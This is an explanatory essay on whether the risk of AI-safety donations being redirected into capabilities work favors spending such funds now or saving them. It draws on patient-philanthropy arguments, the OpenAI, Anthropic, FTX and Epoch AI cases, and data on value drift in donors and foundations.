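# Does the risk of capture by capabilities work favor spending AI-safety funds now or later?

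## What is the risk, and why does it bear on when to spend?

AI-safety funds are money that people give, pledge or save to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. Whoever holds this money must decide when to spend it as well as what to spend it on. A donor with $100 million could grant all of it this year to research groups and policy organizations, or invest it and make the grants in ten years. Based on figures in the forum essay *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, shares worldwide have returned about 5.2% a year above inflation over the past 125 years. At 5% a year, the $100 million would grow to about $163 million after inflation.

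Waiting ten years therefore buys 63% more safety work, provided that the money is still there and still goes to safety. The second condition matters more in this field than in most. Safety research and work on building powerful AI draw on many of the same people and much of the same knowledge, so money meant for safety can end up paying for building powerful AI.

### The ordinary reasons to save or to spend

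A donor who waits gains knowledge as well as an investment return. Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) point out in the introduction to their podcast interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to...* that nobody two hundred years ago could have known malaria nets were a good buy, because nobody knew about germs. Ten years is a much shorter wait, but a donor to AI safety would at least see which lines of research had produced useful results.

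But money held for later may disappear before it is spent. The need for it may also pass, either because the catastrophe has already happened or because AI has made everyone so rich that philanthropy has little left to do. Good opportunities may close too. A commenter on *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* imagines that other donors fully fund the best charities within five years, so a donor who waited misses the opportunity and five years of its benefits. Finally, some work has to be done in order. Wiblin compares this to a building, whose top floor can't be built at the same time as the ground floor. His guest thought that this mostly amounts to diminishing returns within each year, which is a reason to spend something every year but not to spend everything at once.

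Economists fold dangers of this sort into a discount rate, the yearly rate at which good done later counts for less. For a donor the reason is not that people alive in ten years matter less, a view that the economist Frank Ramsey called "ethically indefensible". The reason is that the later good may never happen. Dickens (2020), in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, lists four ways in which this can come about:

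- All money becomes useless, through extinction, economic collapse or a superintelligent AI.
- The donor loses access to the money.
- The donor keeps the money but uses it in ways that the donor of today would not approve of.
- The openings for doing good get worse. (They may also get better, which pushes the rate down.)

His estimates, excluding the openings, add up to between 0.5% and 2.3% a year for an institution, though he calls them extremely preliminary guesses. Even at 2.3%, good done ten years from now counts for about 79% as much as good done today. The donor's $163 million would then count as much as $129 million today, so on those numbers she should wait.

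### Patient philanthropy

The guest in that interview was Philip Trammell, an economist then at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, who has done more than anyone to develop the argument for waiting. He uses "patient philanthropy" to mean investing charitable money for a long time, perhaps centuries, and spending it when it can do the most good. He analyzed the idea formally in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020).

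Trammell's argument starts from the interest rate. Suppose people will be richer next year, so that helping someone will cost 4% more, and a dollar invested today will become $1.06. Ordinary investors demand the extra 2% because they are impatient, caring less about their wellbeing next year than now and less about their descendants than themselves. A donor who cares equally about wellbeing whenever it occurs still earns that 2%, and it compounds every year. Similarly, Trammell says a hundred-year lease on land costs about 90% of the price of outright ownership, so someone willing to wait a century can buy ownership from then on for about a tenth of the full price.

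He adds that later donors will know more, and that the present is unlikely to be the moment in history when money can do the most. He thinks a better moment will probably come and that donors should have money ready for it. In 2021 he and others started a Patient Philanthropy Fund based on this idea. It opened with $1 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and aimed to reach $100 million (Inside Philanthropy, 2021).

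*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (Bouchard 2025) disputes this with the example of a donor who has $10 billion and can save at least 1,818,000 lives now through charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. If the donor instead invests the money for a century at 7%, it grows to $8.68 trillion. But if poor countries have by then become as rich as the United States is today, saving a life costs $7.5 million, and the fortune saves only 1,157,000 lives. Trammell replied in a comment on the essay that his argument doesn't depend on waiting exactly a hundred years and allows for a significant risk of expropriation each year. He said it implies only that there is probably some later date at which giving does more good, so long as impatient people set interest rates and impatient funders supply most of the money.

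When to spend depends a good deal on what other funders do. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models two funders of the same cause who differ in patience. In the simplest equilibrium, the impatient funder pays for everything up to some date and the patient one pays for everything after it. Applied to AI safety, the model implies that a patient donor would hold back for as long as others are spending freely.

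Trammell made an exception for AI, however. He told Wiblin and colleagues that if transformative AI is coming soon, donors have an important but brief opportunity to spend and should take it. This applied to people who expected it within about a decade; for those who expected it later, he found the answer ambiguous. He also mentioned ways AI could favor saving, such as higher returns and more secure property. The $100 million donor's ten-year plan puts her right at his cutoff.

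### Capture and the other ways of losing money

Trammell estimated a half-percent yearly risk that a long-lived institution loses its money or its purpose, though he called this figure "very tentative". He conceded that a high enough rate would make it right to spend immediately. Whether the rate is that high for AI safety depends on the risk of capture by capabilities work, which neither his estimate nor Dickens's list includes separately.

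Capture is the redirection of AI-safety funds, or of what they paid for, into capabilities work, meaning work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful. Consider four things that might happen to the $100 million in year six, of which only the last is capture. The trustees of the donor's foundation could lose interest in AI and fund opera instead. A court could award the money to someone else's creditors. The staff could spend it on offices and benefits for themselves. Or the trustees could invest it in a frontier company, one that trains the most capable AI models, because they have persuaded themselves that having a careful company at the front of the race is the best protection.

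The opera is a case of value drift, a change over time in what a person or institution wants to do with its resources. Trammell's examples include medieval religious orders that took vows of poverty and owned palaces two centuries later. An institution can drift without any visible break. One commenter on Dickens's essay pointed to the Catholic Church, which has lasted since the eleventh century and now promotes quite different things. The court's award is expropriation, the loss of saved resources to an outside party through seizure, lawsuit or fraud. The offices are waste. *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, an essay in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*, tracks this kind of loss in the tax returns of American foundations and finds that administrative expenses relative to grants rise by about 12% once the last living donor dies.

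If $100 million meant for AI safety goes to opera, creditors or offices, the field loses $100 million. Investing it in a frontier company causes the same loss and also buys the company chips. Capture differs from the other losses because the money may work against the purpose for which it was given. Under an ordinary discount rate, a lost dollar counts as zero. If a captured dollar does harm, it should count as less than zero, so a donor who treats capture as just another way to lose money will underrate it.

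The categories overlap, because value drift and expropriation are ways to lose safety money, and capture means the money ends up supporting capabilities work. If trustees come to favor frontier companies and fund them, value drift has led to capture. A frontier company that won safety money in a lawsuit would be capturing it through expropriation. Capture can also happen without either, for example when a grant funds a technique that was meant to make models easier to control but mainly helps companies sell them.

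What counts as capture also depends on who is judging. Someone who believes that AI will be safer if cautious people build it first may regard the investment in the frontier company as safety spending, possibly the best kind, and so see little or no capture. Disagreement about how likely capture is will often turn out to be disagreement about whether such investments count as safety spending.

### What there is to capture

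The donor's $100 million was an investment account, but safety money takes several forms, and capture can reach all of them.

Cash and funds are the simplest case. They may be in a personal account, a foundation's endowment or a donor-advised fund, which is a charitable account that gives the donor a tax deduction immediately and lets them choose the recipients later. Donor-advised funds in the United States held almost $150 billion for all causes, according to the 2020 count that Trammell cites. That money must go to charity, but a donor's promise to spend it on AI safety usually isn't binding. Capture requires only that whoever directs the account comes to prefer a different recipient.

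Some donors hold shares in AI companies, for example because they founded or backed a company such as Anthropic and have pledged part of their stake. Their savings are tied to capabilities work even before any money is redirected to it, because they have more to give away when the company does well and so have a reason to want the company to do well.

Grants already made can also end up supporting capabilities work. A nonprofit may still have most of a grant in the bank when it changes direction, or it may become a developer of frontier models, as OpenAI did. By then the donor has no say unless she wrote conditions into the grant.

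Donors ultimately pay for people and institutions, however, including a researcher's training, a team that works well together, a body of methods, and a reputation. A frontier company can hire the researcher, or the whole team, without taking anyone's money. The donor's money still went where she sent it, but the people it supported now work for the company.

### A yearly hazard

The capture hazard is the chance per year that a dollar still saved for safety is diverted to capabilities work. Suppose it is 5%, a figure chosen to make the arithmetic easy, since no published estimate seems to exist. After one year, an average of $95 million of the original $100 million remains for safety. In the second year, 5% of that $95 million is lost, which leaves $90.25 million. After ten years, the remaining share is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The last column of the table adds the 5% investment return.

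| Capture hazard per year | Still safe after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Average safe money after 10 years, from $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% | $155 million |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% | $147 million |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% | $98 million |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% | $57 million |

At a 5% yearly risk of capture, the risk cancels the return, and a donor who waits ten years has slightly less for safety, on average, than she started with. A commenter on *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* approximates this by subtracting the yearly chance of losing the money from the return, so a 1% chance reduces a 5.2% return to 4.2%. This shortcut still treats captured money as worthless rather than harmful, so it overstates the case for waiting.

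The 60% figure is the chance that a single account is still intact or, across many separate donors, roughly the share of their combined savings that survives. Dickens points out that splitting money among several holders makes a total loss much less likely, but the risk still lowers the average return.

Uncertainty about the loss rate somewhat favors saving because, as Trammell argues, most of the value of saving lies in the cases where the rate turns out to be low. If the rate is equally likely to be zero or 10% a year, the average share still safe after ten years is 67%, compared with 60% for a certain 5%. The gap is much larger after fifty years (50% against 8%), but that matters little to a donor worried about AI in the next decade.

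All of this assumes a constant hazard. But the hazard might start at 1% and rise by one percentage point a year, perhaps because AI companies grow richer and want more talent. About 57% would then be safe after ten years, nearly the same as with a flat 5%. After five years, though, 86% would be safe instead of 77%, and by the tenth year the hazard would be twice the investment return. A donor facing that path could save for a few years with little loss, but should spend before the hazard exceeds the return. If the hazard instead falls over time, the early years are the most dangerous, and money that survives them is safer to keep saving.

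The arithmetic also wrongly assumes that a dollar is safe once granted, since the researcher it pays for can leave for a frontier company. If grants and the people they fund are also captured by capabilities work at 5% a year, spending early does not protect the money. The timing decision depends on how much safer spent money is than saved money. Spent money does have the advantage of funding safety research before it is captured. A researcher who leaves in year six has already done five years of that research, while savings captured that year have funded none.

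## How has AI-safety money ended up in frontier development so far?

Discussions of capture often return to OpenAI, Anthropic and Epoch AI. Critics say that in each case, money or people from AI safety ended up helping to build more powerful AI. How these cases bear on when a donor should spend depends on whether the diverted money was a grant already made, an investment in a company, or savings waiting to be spent. Only diverted savings count toward the capture hazard, while a diverted grant weakens the case for spending early.

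### Donations to OpenAI

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a court order from January 2026, documents much of what happened to its donations, using emails and testimony from a lawsuit Musk later brought. The founders feared what AI might do without constraints. They agreed that safety should be "a first-class requirement", that a foundation would own the technology, and that the organization would not exist for anyone's private gain. But they also thought "someone other than Google" should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across most tasks. So from the beginning, donors were funding an attempt to build powerful AI, in the hope that this group would do it more safely.

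Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, initially at $5 million a quarter, and $12.7 million of it went on office rent. Other donors gave more than $90 million, according to OpenAI (2024). Donations totaled roughly $135 million, although the founders had announced a commitment of $1 billion.

Another donor was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In March 2017 it announced a grant of $30 million over three years, much more than it had given to any other group working on AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains why. The grantmaker expected more benefit from a partnership with OpenAI than from the money itself. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee the organization's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy thought that if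 transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that only worked on reducing risk.

Open Philanthropy also knew what it was funding, since it wrote that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art. So it's hard to say that anyone diverted this money. Open Philanthropy accepted some capabilities work in exchange for a seat on the board. An outsider might still wonder how well placed it was to judge that trade. It disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were also Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

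### The for-profit arm

In 2017 the founders concluded that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year, more than they could raise in donations, and they discussed starting a for-profit company. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, but according to the FindLaw text of the order he also insisted that OpenAI stay philanthropic. In September he told the others that he would stop paying until they committed to the nonprofit, because otherwise he was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup".

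Altman and Brockman assured Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit. But in November, Brockman wrote in his private files that they couldn't say they were committed to it, because that would have been a lie if they converted to a for-profit three months later. Musk left the board in February 2018. A few weeks later, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plans.

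OpenAI announced its for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, on March 11, 2019 (OpenAI 2019). The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board, which included Karnofsky, controlled the company. The nonprofit then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023.

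In this case, the money had already been granted, and in 2019 OpenAI moved the staff and technology that donors had paid for. Some donations were still arriving, though. Musk paid the rent until September 2020, eighteen months after the announcement, and the last year of Open Philanthropy's grant probably came after it too.

It is less clear how much of this was capture, because OpenAI did capabilities work both before and after it announced the new company in 2019. OpenAI said then that its day-to-day work was not changing and that it would follow the same research plan at greater pace and scale. Donors who had funded a nonprofit's AI research had, without choosing to, helped start a company that could raise far more than they had given. Microsoft's first investment alone was about seven times the total donations.

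Most recently, on October 28, 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation still appoints the company's board and can replace its directors. But all except one of the Foundation's directors also joined the company's board, so the two boards have mostly the same members.

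Donors gave about $135 million and the OpenAI Foundation now owns nearly a thousand times as much, which a defender of the conversion could cite in its favor. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced that the Foundation would begin by committing $25 billion to two areas, curing diseases and "AI resilience", which covers technical work to reduce the risks from AI. If a tenth of that went to reducing the dangers of advanced AI, it would be many times what the donors gave, but Taylor did not say how the money would be split between the two areas. The Foundation's wealth also consists largely of shares in a frontier company, and a donor who thinks that OpenAI sped up a dangerous race would not regard a share of its profits as compensation.

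### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in August 2024, accusing OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by turning the organization into a closed, profit-making company. He wanted damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm and Altman to lose his seat on the board, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had never promised to stay a nonprofit forever. It also said Musk had agreed in late 2017 that it needed a for-profit company, and had asked to be its majority owner and chief executive.

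OpenAI tried to stop the case before trial by arguing that a donor has no right to enforce a charitable trust, and that Musk had given up his interest in the money anyway by sending it through donor-advised funds and an intermediary charity. For a long time only California's attorney general could bring such a claim. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor can too, and let the case go to trial. The ruling matters to other AI-safety donors, some of whom also give through donor-advised funds.

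After a three-week trial, the jury took about two hours on May 18, 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. The jury applied a three-year limit and did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). It answered only two of the eight questions on its verdict form (MLex, *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

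No court has decided whether OpenAI misused its donations, but Musk's lawsuit against it shows how hard it is for a donor to get captured money back. The jury found that any harm to Musk came before the cutoff dates for his claims, which International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) puts between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim. OpenAI had changed in steps, with a draft plan in 2018, a capped-profit company in 2019 and larger investments after that. A donor watching such a gradual change may not be sure that anything has gone wrong until it is too late to sue.

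### Investments in Anthropic

In 2021 a group of researchers, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI after a dispute with its leaders and founded Anthropic, promising to put safety first. Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. Both men were already among the largest donors to AI safety.

This money was an investment, and whether it was ever AI-safety money depends on what the investors would otherwise have done with it. Safety research lost nothing if Tallinn would have put his share into another startup, but if he would have given it to safety research, the field lost those grants, at least until he sold the shares. Unlike a donor who makes a grant, an investor can get the money back and give it away later.

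Anthropic's founders and backers deny that this was capture. They expect other companies to build powerful AI whatever safety-minded people do, and think it better to have a careful company among the leaders. They say such a company can study the most capable models directly, show its rivals that safety measures are practical, and speak to governments with more authority. Defenders cite Anthropic's public stand for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Some add that the world spends perhaps 250 times as much on AI capabilities as on safety, so donors should look for projects that might do a great deal of good, even at some risk of harm.

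Critics reply that Anthropic began as a safety company and now advances the frontier itself. Their case against its founders begins with their work at OpenAI, where Dario Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of the early large language models. According to the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, Amodei wanted to scale up its language models as fast as possible but delay their release, so that OpenAI could gain a lead over less careful competitors and use the time to make the models safe. Critics think this showed everyone else what to build.

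Much of this disagreement depends on whether other companies would have done the same thing at about the same time. Critics note that Google's leaders did not invest heavily in language models until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and that Chinese companies also waited. If so, the people who built GPT-3 may have brought progress forward by years. But this argument is stronger against the founders' work at OpenAI than against the early investment in Anthropic, because ChatGPT had already prompted the large companies to compete by the time Anthropic released a chatbot in March 2023. Tallinn and Moskovitz may have sped up a race that had already begun.

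It also matters whether rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices or only try to match its products. The two sides disagree about what would have happened without Anthropic, so tracing where the money went can't settle whether the investment was capture.

### What happened to FTX's stake

Another early investor was Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a major funder of work on AI risk. Unchained reported that he bought about 8% of Anthropic for $500 million through an FTX subsidiary. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its shares in Anthropic passed to the bankruptcy estate, which had to repay the exchange's customers and other creditors.

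A judge allowed FTX's bankruptcy estate to sell its stake in Anthropic (Blockworks, *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules*). In March 2024 the estate agreed to sell two-thirds of the stake to 24 buyers for $884 million (The Block, *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*). The largest buyer, ATIC Third International Investment, paid about $500 million. It has ties to the government of Abu Dhabi, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. The trading firm Jane Street and funds managed by Fidelity also bought shares. Bankman-Fried had paid about $333 million for that two-thirds, so the estate made a profit of roughly $550 million.

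If he had intended to give this profit to AI safety, the field lost it to creditors, who had a far better claim to it. Anthropic kept the original $500 million, because selling existing shares doesn't take money back from the company that issued them. A safety donor who invests in a frontier company can lose in the same way, because the company can spend the money on its models immediately, while the charity has to wait for a gain that lawsuits or creditors may take first.

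The $500 million was probably never safety money, though. It came from a company that had taken its customers' deposits, and Bankman-Fried stood to profit from the investment like any other investor. This case is better evidence of the danger of relying on a single donor's fortune than of a safety fund turning to capabilities work.

### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that collects data on AI and forecasts its progress. When it announced itself in 2022, it described its aim as supporting AI strategy and improving forecasts of transformative AI. Its main funder has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists five grants from Open Philanthropy between June 2022 and March 2025, which add up to about $13.3 million. Tallinn gave another $600,000 from a donor-advised fund.

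On April 17, 2025, three staff members left to start a company. In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) proposed to build simulated workplaces where AI agents could learn people's jobs by practicing them. They wanted to make "the full automation of the economy" possible as soon as they could. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) covered the angry reaction.

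There is no public record of Epoch's grants going to Mechanize, which was funded by private investors such as Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. But Mechanize's three founders came from Epoch and brought knowledge they had gained while donors were paying them. Critics believe this counts as capture, because money meant to reduce the risks from AI gave the founders time to develop their idea.

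Others answer that Epoch AI was never a safety organization. It describes itself as neutral on whether AI progress is good, and acknowledges that many of its projects may help advance the technology. For example, it worked with OpenAI to develop a leading mathematics test for AI models. The founders of Mechanize had also been open about their doubts that AI was especially dangerous, so a funder who read their writing had little reason to expect them to avoid capabilities work.

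The donors did get several years of research for their money. Coefficient Giving seems to have thought the grants worthwhile, since it gave Epoch $8.5 million in the month Mechanize launched and about $26 million more during 2026. Mechanize may also fail, as most startups do, in which case losing three employees to it would do little harm.

It is harder to say what should happen to unspent donations when an organization's views change. In early 2023 Epoch was raising funds to cover its work through September 2025. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, has said that he became more skeptical of AI risk as he learned more. He stayed at Epoch, whose staff hold a range of views, and nobody has shown that he broke a promise to donors. But a donor who gives an organization two or three years of funding at once is trusting that its views won't change during that time.

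This complicates the choice between spending and saving, because money given away can remain at risk of capture until it is spent. Suppose the donor with $100 million gives all of it this year to groups that will spend it over the next five years. After the first year, most of the money is still unspent and at risk, but it is now in the groups' accounts and she can no longer redirect it. She could make yearly grants instead, but her grantees would then find it harder to hire people and would depend more on her approval.

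### How many of these were savings?

The table sorts the cases by the form the money was in when it shifted toward frontier development. The people who made or received the payments would not consider some of these cases capture.

| Case | Sum | Stated purpose | What it became | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donations to OpenAI, 2016–2020 | About $135 million in all | AGI for the public's benefit | Staff and technology of a frontier company | Grants already made |
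| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million | Influence over safety and governance | The same | Grant already made |
| Tallinn and Moskovitz in Anthropic, 2021 | Part of a $124 million round | A company that puts safety first | Capital for a frontier company | Investment |
| FTX's stake in Anthropic | About $500 million | Unclear | Capital for a frontier company, then repayment of creditors | Investment |
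| Grants to Epoch AI, June 2022 to March 2025 | About $13.3 million from its main funder | Data and forecasts on AI | Research, and the training of Mechanize's founders | Grants already made |

None of these is an undisputed case of savings set aside for AI safety and then captured. The closest comes from OpenAI's 2019 announcement, which named LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation among the first investors in the for-profit arm. But nothing suggests that the foundation had set the money aside for AI safety, and Hoffman, who was on the company's board, may have regarded the investment as a way to help OpenAI's mission.

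The count would rise from none to four if the private fortune of anyone who gives heavily to AI safety counted as savings for safety. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried would then each have moved savings into a frontier company, and Hoffman's foundation would be the fourth case. That is a very broad use of the term. Few people would say that a donor to cancer research had diverted cancer money by investing in a tobacco company, even if they disliked the investment, unless the donor had already promised that money to cancer research.

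Even the strict count of zero is weak evidence that savings are safe. Lawsuits, funding announcements and employees starting a company leave public records, but a donor who quietly decides to keep her money in AI shares instead of funding safety research may not. Savings might therefore be diverted from safety work more often than the well-known cases suggest.

Turning the cases into a yearly rate would also require counting the donors whose savings were not lost to capabilities work and how long each held the money. No such count seems to exist. As an illustration, if twenty large donors had each held savings for AI safety for five years, that would make 100 donor-years. If none had lost the money to capabilities work, a rate much above 3% a year would be implausible, because at 3% the chance of no losses is only about 5%. If there had been four losses, the best estimate would be 4% a year,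 and anything from about 1% to 10% would fit the data reasonably well.

The $100 million donor could reasonably wait ten years at the low end of that range but not at the high end. She can't tell from hand-picked cases which end to expect. She also can't use them to estimate the rate at which grants end up in frontier development, because OpenAI and Epoch are famous for what happened there, and nobody has compared them with all the safety grants that went as planned.

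## How often do endowments and donors drift from their purpose?

There are too few AI cases to estimate a yearly rate of drift, so a donor who wants one has to use other evidence. Charitable foundations have existed for centuries, and there is some data on how long people keep giving in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good and supplies much of the money for AI safety.

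### Long-lived institutions

Dickens (2020) estimates donors' risks of expropriation and value drift separately. For expropriation, he used stock market records from 23 countries between 1900 and 2018. In two of them, Russia and China, a revolution wiped out investors. That is a rate of about 0.07% per country per year, or 0.05% when weighted by market size. Both countries were poor and unstable at the time, so he thinks the risk is lower in a rich country. Market records don't show cases where a government seizes only one person's assets, so he suggests doubling the weighted rate to 0.1%, although he suspects that is too high.

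At 0.1% a year, the donor with $100 million has a 1% chance of losing it over ten years, which hardly matters. But this figure leaves out fraud and lawsuits, and FTX's founder stopped being an AI-safety funder because of fraud.

Dickens had much less evidence on value drift in institutions. He used Trammell's estimate of 0.5% a year, based on a quick look at institutions from the past thousand years that were intended to last and had fairly well-defined values. The figure also includes expropriation, because it is often hard to tell why an old institution failed. Dickens also cites an estimate that nations have a 0.5% chance per year of ceasing to exist. At 0.5% a year, half of all institutions would be gone after about 140 years.

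As the comment about the Catholic Church suggests, this figure probably overstates how stable institutions are, because some survivors have changed their values. The sample is probably biased the same way, because a foundation that drifted from its purpose within a decade is less likely to appear in history books than one that lasted three centuries.

Dickens hoped that drift might become rarer over time, as institutions that keep their values gain wealth at the expense of those that don't. A commenter replied that institutions that can change also have advantages, much as species that evolve often replace those that don't. Dickens then narrowed his claim, saying that institutions that keep their values gain this advantage only if they also spend slowly enough for their wealth to grow faster than the economy.

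Splitting a cause's money among many donors protects the cause only if the donors drift independently, as Dickens had assumed they mostly would. A commenter objected that a whole movement can collapse or adopt worse priorities, and Dickens agreed that a collapse was "unpleasantly plausible". A single funder also held more than half of the movement's money in 2020. If AI-safety donors drift together, the $100 million donor is likely to change her mind just when other funding disappears and her money would be most useful.

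### People who stop giving

Savoie (2018), in *Empirical data on value drift*, followed up on 38 people he met during his first year in effective altruism. He classed 16 of them as "50% donors" and 22 as "10% donors", based on how much of their lives, not just their money, they devoted to the movement. Five years later, 9 of the 16 and 8 of the 22 were still at their original level. Most of those he asked had been confident that they would stay altruistic. Many had since started work, moved to another city, married or had children.

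Savoie knew this was a convenience sample. He had lost touch with some of the people who left, so the true losses may have been larger. But most of the 50% donors who cut back kept giving at the lower level, and only about two of the 16 stopped entirely.

In 2020, staff at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice within the movement, gathered several more samples. The table converts the main results into yearly rates, assuming people left at a steady pace.

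| Group | People | Years | Lost | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savoie's 10% donors | 22 | 5 | 64% cut back or stopped | 18% |
| Savoie's 50% donors | 16 | 5 | 44% cut back or stopped | 11% |
| People who took a survey of the movement in 2014 | About 1,500 | 4 | About 40% no longer responding | 12% |
| Everyone at a weekend retreat in 2014 | 69 | 6 | 14% stopped | 3% |
| Speakers at that retreat | 24 | 6 | 4% stopped | 0.7% |
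| Early team at the Centre for Effective Altruism | 17 | 9 | 18% stopped | 2% |

The rates vary so much partly because the groups differ in commitment and partly because "cut back" is a much looser test than "stopped". Some people may be missing from the later survey only because they chose not to fill it in. The samples are also tiny. Only one of the 24 speakers left, which is compatible with a true loss of up to about 20% over six years.

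The staff's own best guess was that 10% of the most committed members would reduce their involvement over five years, compared with 40% of those who had taken a giving pledge but had few other ties to the movement. That is about 2% and 10% a year. They expected the rate to fall the longer someone stayed. They also assumed the movement would continue much as it was, but warned, two years before FTX collapsed, that it had not yet been through a major scandal.

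Dickens had estimated from earlier data of this kind that individual drift was about 10% a year. That now looks too high for a very committed donor, though it may be right for an ordinary one.

None of these figures can be applied directly to a foundation. When someone leaves the movement, the loss is mostly donations from her future income, whereas a foundation that drifts takes its whole endowment with it. People also tend to leave early, when they have few friends in the movement and their lives are changing quickly. A foundation's charter, board and staff slow its drift, and the danger increases when the founder dies and strangers take over. The $100 million donor is somewhere in between, since she is one person who might change her mind, but she doesn't need to worry about successors for a while.

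Savoie also didn't count a change of cause as drift. A donor who switched from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, to malaria nets would still have counted as fully committed. That makes sense for measuring altruism, but AI safety would have lost the money.

He advised people who want to give later to put the money in a donor-advised fund, where they can't spend it on themselves. This protects well against the kind of drift he studied but less well against capture, because the donor can still choose any charity.

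### Donors who set a closing date

Some donors have tried to prevent drift by limiting how long their foundations last. The best-known early example is Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck. In April 1928 he gave his foundation about $2 million more, bringing it to $20 million, and told the trustees to spend everything within 25 years of his death. His grandson and biographer Peter Ascoli describes this in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald’s Crusade*. Rosenwald also limited most trustees to six consecutive years on the board.

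He thought that perpetual foundations almost always become bureaucratic and "perfunctory", and that later generations could pay for their own needs. He liked to cite charities that had outlived their purpose, such as a St. Louis fund for travelers heading west by covered wagon, which had money it couldn't legally spend because the railroad had replaced the wagons.

Rosenwald died in January 1932. His fund closed in 1948, nine years before the deadline, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Protecting Your Legacy*. Investment losses hurt the fund more than drift did. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rosenwald Fund a Precursor of the Gates Foundation* reports that all its assets were in Sears stock, which fell from $190 a share in 1929 to $10 in June 1932.

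Rosenwald worried that later trustees would be too timid, not that they would betray him, though he is sometimes cited as a donor who distrusted them. In a birthday message printed in the Jewish Daily Bulletin, he declared his confidence in "living trustees" and opposed control by the "dead hand" of the donor. He would probably have been pleased if his trustees had taken up a new, more important cause. A donor worried about capture has the opposite concern, that her trustees might see building AI as an exciting new use for the money.

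John M. Olin's worry was closer to hers. Olin, who owned a chemical and munitions company, wanted his foundation to defend free enterprise. He had read Rosenwald, but he was alarmed by the news that Henry Ford II had left the board of the Ford Foundation. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group that monitors foundations, quotes at length from Ford's resignation letter of December 1976. In it, Ford called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and complained that its staff hardly recognized this. Olin concluded that if this could happen to the Ford Foundation with a member of the family on its board, it could certainly happen to his own.

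James Piereson, the Olin Foundation's executive director, wrote in a 2002 article for the Philanthropy Roundtable that Olin had told his trustees to spend the foundation's money within their working lifetimes. Most were business associates about a generation younger than he was, who understood what he wanted. Olin left the foundation about $50 million when he died in 1982, and it received another $100 million when his wife died in 1993. By about 2000 it was giving away some $20 million a year, roughly a fifth of its assets and four times the legal minimum. It stopped making grants in 2005, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords*.

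Piereson's account suggests that Olin's plan worked. His foundation was still funding conservative think tanks and programs in law and economics twenty years after his death. But nobody knows whether it would have drifted without a deadline, because Olin had also chosen like-minded trustees, and that alone may have been enough to prevent drift.

Closing also caused problems. The foundation became reluctant to start new programs, because these can take five or ten years to mature. It also had trouble keeping staff who knew their jobs were about to end. Piereson warned against "windfall" gifts, large grants that a foundation makes near the end just to get rid of the money. An AI-safety donor who hurries to spend before her money is captured could easily make the same mistake.

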